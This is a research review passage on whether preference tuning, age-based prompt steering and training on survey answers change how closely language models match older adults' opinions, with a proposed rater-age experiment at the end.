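Differences between older and younger raters' choices are only indirect evidence of how much older raters would change a model. A more direct test is to change one part of the process and see whether the model's answers change. Researchers have changed the raters, the replies that raters choose from, the prompt and the training data, but few report results for people aged 65 and over.

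Some of these changes reveal more about the cause of the age gap than others. If replacing young raters with older ones removed the gap, that would be good evidence that the raters caused it. But training a model on older adults' survey answers might remove the gap whatever its cause.

### Tuning on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tuned seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on ratings from different social groups. They recruited 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

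All the prompts were about gender, so differences between groups of raters could not come from the groups choosing different subjects. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety filtering. To vary the answers, they sometimes told the model to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

They then built matching training sets with equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They used direct preference optimisation to tune a separate copy of each model on each set, and GPT-4o-mini to score the copies' answers.

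| Ratings used for tuning | Quality scored | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models. Changing the raters can therefore change a model even when the subject matter and the tuning method stay the same.

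In each comparison, the model tuned on the more lenient group's ratings scored worse. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and models tuned on men's ratings wrote more toxic answers. Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, and models tuned on their ratings showed less of it.

These effects are modest compared with that of tuning itself. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. How conflicting ratings were combined also mattered more than the raters' gender. Each answer had about three raters, who disagreed in 85% of cases. Averaging their ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, while taking a majority vote lowered it by only 0.158. Both methods leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. If the same holds for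 age, a developer with only a few older raters would do better to average ratings than to take a majority vote.

Ali and colleagues left age out of their comparison of groups because it had no consistent effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness, the two qualities they used for tuning. The one clear age difference was that people aged 51–60 rated the answers 40.6% less helpful than younger participants did. But only 46 participants were over 60, and they supplied 230 ratings of each quality, so the study could easily have missed a difference between them and younger people. A balanced comparison would also have meant cutting the youngest group's 2,425 ratings of each quality to 230.

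In the experiment, models tuned on women's toxicity ratings differed in toxicity from those tuned on men's, but not significantly in emotional awareness. If tuning is usually this specific, older raters' judgments about tone would do little to change a model's answers on immigration or religion, though the experiment did not measure whether survey answers changed. That would count against the idea that models pick up raters' opinions from their judgments about other things, but two qualities are weak evidence for a general rule.

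### When raters have too little to choose from

Hiring older raters cannot change a model much if the replies they compare all express the same values. Zhang and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by simulating raters who always wanted the same thing.

They took the opening messages of the conversations in PRISM and used GPT-4o as the rater. For each pair of replies, it chose the one closer to one of four values: traditional (religion and custom), secular, survival (economic and physical security) or self-expression (individual autonomy). The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices with three tuning methods and also tried putting ten examples in the prompt. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the judge found the changed model's answers closer to the chosen value than the original model's. A win rate of 50% would mean no change.

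The tuned models' win rates stayed close to 50% with ordinary replies but rose to about 70–90% when the researchers asked one model for varied replies.

Tuning on the simulated raters' choices barely changed the models, even though the raters all had the same preference and applied it to every pair. The ordinary replies were so alike that even a firm preference had little effect on the data. Raising older adults' share of a real pool from 5% to 23% would be a much weaker change, since older people disagree among themselves and most of the raters would still be younger. A developer could therefore balance raters' ages and see little change in the model even if older people wanted different answers.

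Drawing replies from more models did not solve the problem. In most tests, PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, worked no better than replies from a single model. Making word choice more random didn't reliably produce more varied values either.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The same AI judge chose the training examples and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. In a check against hand-labelled pairs, the judge was right about 86% of the time on traditional and secular values and 78% on the other two. The experiment also concerned values, which are only loosely related to age, and plenty of older people would prefer the secular reply.

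Zhang and colleagues used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of human comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each country they made a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total. The typical participant in the full dataset made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Participants also explained 44% of their choices in writing, so researchers could check whether older people prefer replies for different reasons. The dataset makes age easier to study, but the tuning experiments did not use raters' ages.

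### Stating an age in the prompt

Steering a model with a prompt is much cheaper than collecting new ratings. In the best-known test, Santurkar and colleagues steered the OpinionQA models toward 22 groups, none of them an age group, on 500 divisive questions. The prompts identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member.

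The score for each question came from whichever of the three prompt wordings gave the best match. This overstates how well steering would work in practice, because a user cannot know in advance which wording will work best. Even so, the improvements were modest. In most cases, steering raised every group's score by a similar amount, so the groups that started behind stayed behind. If age works the same way, steering would improve the match with older adults without narrowing the age gap.

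Liu and colleagues tested age by telling ChatGPT to suppose that it was from a particular country and in a particular age range, then comparing its answers with those of real people. For Americans, the prompts brought no improvement in eight of the 13 categories of values.

Telling ChatGPT its age did work on a question about how often people get news from the radio. It reported more frequent use when told it was older, as older Americans do. This habit is well known, and may be easier for a model to reproduce than older people's views on religion or the economy. Liu and colleagues did not have the time or money to try more elaborate prompts, and they tested a version of GPT-3.5, so newer models might do better.

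A more recent result is somewhat more encouraging. When Williams and colleagues told Microsoft's Phi-3 to answer as a member of a group, its answers moved closer to that group's. This held for nine of the ten groups they studied, including "old people" (born in 1980 or earlier), but not for liberals.

Steering improved the match but made Phi-3's answers even less varied. The model often gave the same answer every time, as if everyone in the group agreed. A prompt that improves the average match with older people can therefore still misrepresent how much they disagree. OpinionGPT, the version tuned on each group's Reddit replies, often had the opposite fault and showed more disagreement than the real group.

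A developer might also try steering the reward model toward different answers, for example by telling it that the user is 70. Elle tested this with the same three kinds of wording, covering 12 traits and 180 groups. Steering did not reliably bring a model closer to the group named in the prompt, and most models did better without it. The changes were statistically detectable but small, with effect sizes from 0.064 to 0.148.

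Steering also had side effects. In a separate test on five of the reward models, steering made two more likely to prefer stereotyped statements and one less likely, with little change in the other two.

These results combine many traits, so they don't show how reward models respond to age in particular. But a reward model trained without raters' ages has little chance to learn which answers a 70-year-old would prefer.

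### Training on survey answers

If raters' choices carry too little information about opinions, a developer could train a model directly on opinions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using 3,229 questions from Pew polls that are not in OpinionQA. They gave the model a question and a group, such as people living in the South, and trained it to reproduce how that group had answered.

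The training minimised the KL divergence between the two distributions:

Σ p ln(p / m)

Here p is the share of the group that gave an answer, m is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the answers. If a group splits evenly between two answers, a model that gives them 60% and 40% gets a penalty of 0.02, while one that gives them 90% and 10% gets 0.51. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for either answer approaches zero. Preference tuning tends to favour the majority's answer, but this method penalises a model that gives the minority's answer too little probability.

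The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from each group's real answers on OpinionQA, where lower is better. The middle column gives the researchers' best result from prompting alone.

| Model | Best prompt | After training on survey answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% |

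An even split across the options scores 0.178. Real respondents compared with a random sample of themselves score 0.031, which is the best score one could expect. Training took Llama 3 about two fifths of the way from its best prompted result to that score. The researchers tried to steer each of the four models by naming the group in three simple ways, and in five of those 12 tests the model did worse than an even split.

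The improvement also appeared on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, so the models had learned more than Pew's style of question. Suh and colleagues report that the improvement extended to groups missing from the training data. However, their main results cover the same 22 groups as the steering test by Santurkar and colleagues, so they include no score for older adults.

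Even a large improvement for older adults would be weak evidence about why the gap existed, because this kind of training could correct a mismatch that came from raters, web text or a developer's rules. The training also teaches a model to predict the answers of a group named in the prompt, which is different from changing its default answers.

Training on surveys does not help every model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested a related method that trains a model on the survey answers of whole countries. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and the country's, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. On new questions, Mistral 7B's distance was 0.327 when the prompt only named the country and 0.217 after training. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5 7B's distance rose from 0.394 to 0.539.

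Their own method needs no survey answers for training. It estimates a country's opinions by combining simulated groups:

1. A language model chooses the traits that matter for a question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. The program combines these traits into groups, such as religious women in a certain age range, and estimates each group's share of the population from public statistics.
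3. A language model invents a person for each group, then writes several different viewpoints that people in the group might hold.
4. A language model predicts the survey answers from each viewpoint. The program averages them within each group and then across groups.

Across 131 countries, Wu and colleagues' results were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to real opinion than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on different communities' text. They compared the combined groups with real respondents who shared the same traits, but did not report separate results for older adults.

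Two of their tests are still relevant to age. When they allowed only one viewpoint per group, as if people of the same age, gender and religion thought alike, the average distance from the real groups was 0.381, compared with 0.267 when they allowed several. Age and gender were also not enough by themselves. Adding religion and ethnicity reduced the distance by 0.199 on questions about health and the environment, but by only 0.023 across all subjects.

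Giving every group equal weight produced slightly more accurate results than weighting groups by their share of the population. The simulated answers tended to be worse for larger groups, and weighting by population gave those answers more influence.

The population shares were also rough, because the method multiplies the share for each trait as if the traits were unrelated. Suppose 20% of a country's people are old and 40% are religious. The method would estimate that 8% are both. If 60% of older people are religious, the true figure is 12%, and religious older people get a third less weight than they should. Equal weighting avoids this error but isn't necessarily a fair way to represent a population.

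### Should a model match older adults' opinions?

Whether any of these methods fixes the problem depends on how a model should handle disputed questions. It could give each answer as often as people do, present several views, or take the perspective the user asks for.

Matching the population's spread of opinion is the right goal for simulating a survey. Suh and colleagues intend their models for uses like this, such as testing questions before researchers put them to real people. That goal is harder to defend for a chatbot's own answers, because each person who asks a question gets one reply, and a chatbot that matched the public perfectly would give different people different opinions at random.

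A model that matched public opinion would also repeat the public's mistakes. Wu and colleagues give the example of vaccination, where attitudes differ even though the medical evidence is clear. An accurate forecast of those attitudes would help a health agency plan a campaign, but a chatbot that gave medical advice in the same proportions would mislead some users. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that a model that represents human opinions perfectly may copy human biases.

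Presenting several views avoids some of these problems. An older person could find their own opinion among the answers without telling the chatbot their age, and a younger person would see it too. The work on Community Alignment shows that models can present several views when asked. But someone has to decide which views to include, and few people want several perspectives when they make a simple request, such as for a birthday message.

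Users could choose the perspective a model answers from, but Santurkar and colleagues point out that this could create echo chambers and deepen political divisions. People who never state a perspective would still get the default answer.

A chatbot could try to help those people by inferring their opinions from their age. Liu and colleagues' main objection is that copying the average values of an age group can reinforce stereotypes instead of serving the people in it. For example, older Americans are less likely than younger ones to get information from social media, but many do. If 30% did, a chatbot that assumed none did would be right about most older people but wrong about three in ten.

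The steering results suggest this worry is realistic. Phi-3 often gave a single answer for a whole group, and two of the three models in the loneliness study exaggerated how lonely older people are.

Liu and colleagues recommend paying attention to the individual user instead. A chatbot could detect when someone is confused, then explain more and use fewer new words, without assuming that every older user needs this. This is sensible advice for serving older people well, but it doesn't address which opinions a chatbot should express.

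Leaving the default answers alone is not neutral either. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any reply to a subjective question, even a refusal, expresses an opinion and can influence what the user believes. If the default answers are closer to young people's opinions, older users encounter those opinions more often, whether or not the developer intended it. An age gap is therefore worth investigating even if the developer does not aim to reduce it to zero. For a general chatbot, including older people's views among the answers seems a better aim than matching the percentage of older people who hold each view.

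### An experiment that changes only the raters' ages

Ali and colleagues' design could be adapted to test whether young raters cause the gap. Researchers would train one base model on example answers and make several copies. They would then tune some copies on the choices of raters under 35 and others on those of raters aged 65 and over. The prompts, replies, instructions, number of comparisons and strength of the optimisation penalty would be the same for every copy.

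The replies would have to express different values, or the experiment could fail for the reason Zhang and colleagues identified. The two groups of raters should also come from the same country and have similar education. Because older people are on average more religious, the researchers could run the experiment with and without matching the groups on religion.

All the copies would then answer the same survey, as would the base model and a model that answers at random. The possible results would point to different causes:

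| Result | Most likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| The gap is wider than in the base model with younger raters and narrower with older raters | Raters' ages |
| The gap stays the same as in the base model with both groups | Training text, or the way the score treats older adults' answers |
| The gap changes by the same amount with both groups | Example answers, instructions or optimisation |

The age gaps in OpinionQA are under 0.03, so the researchers would also need to measure how much two tuned models differ by chance. They could split the younger raters into two random halves and tune a model on each. If those two models differed as much as the models tuned on older and younger raters' choices, the experiment would provide no evidence that age mattered.

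Such a test would need far more older raters than the 46 people over 60 in Ali and colleagues' study. Community Alignment might be large enough for a first attempt. If a tenth of its age-balanced participants were 65 or over, and each made the typical 67 comparisons, they would have made about 15,000 in total. But participants wrote their own prompts after the first turn, and sometimes in the first turn too, so older and younger people often judged replies on different subjects. A strict test could use only comparisons of replies to shared prompts, which would leave considerably fewer.
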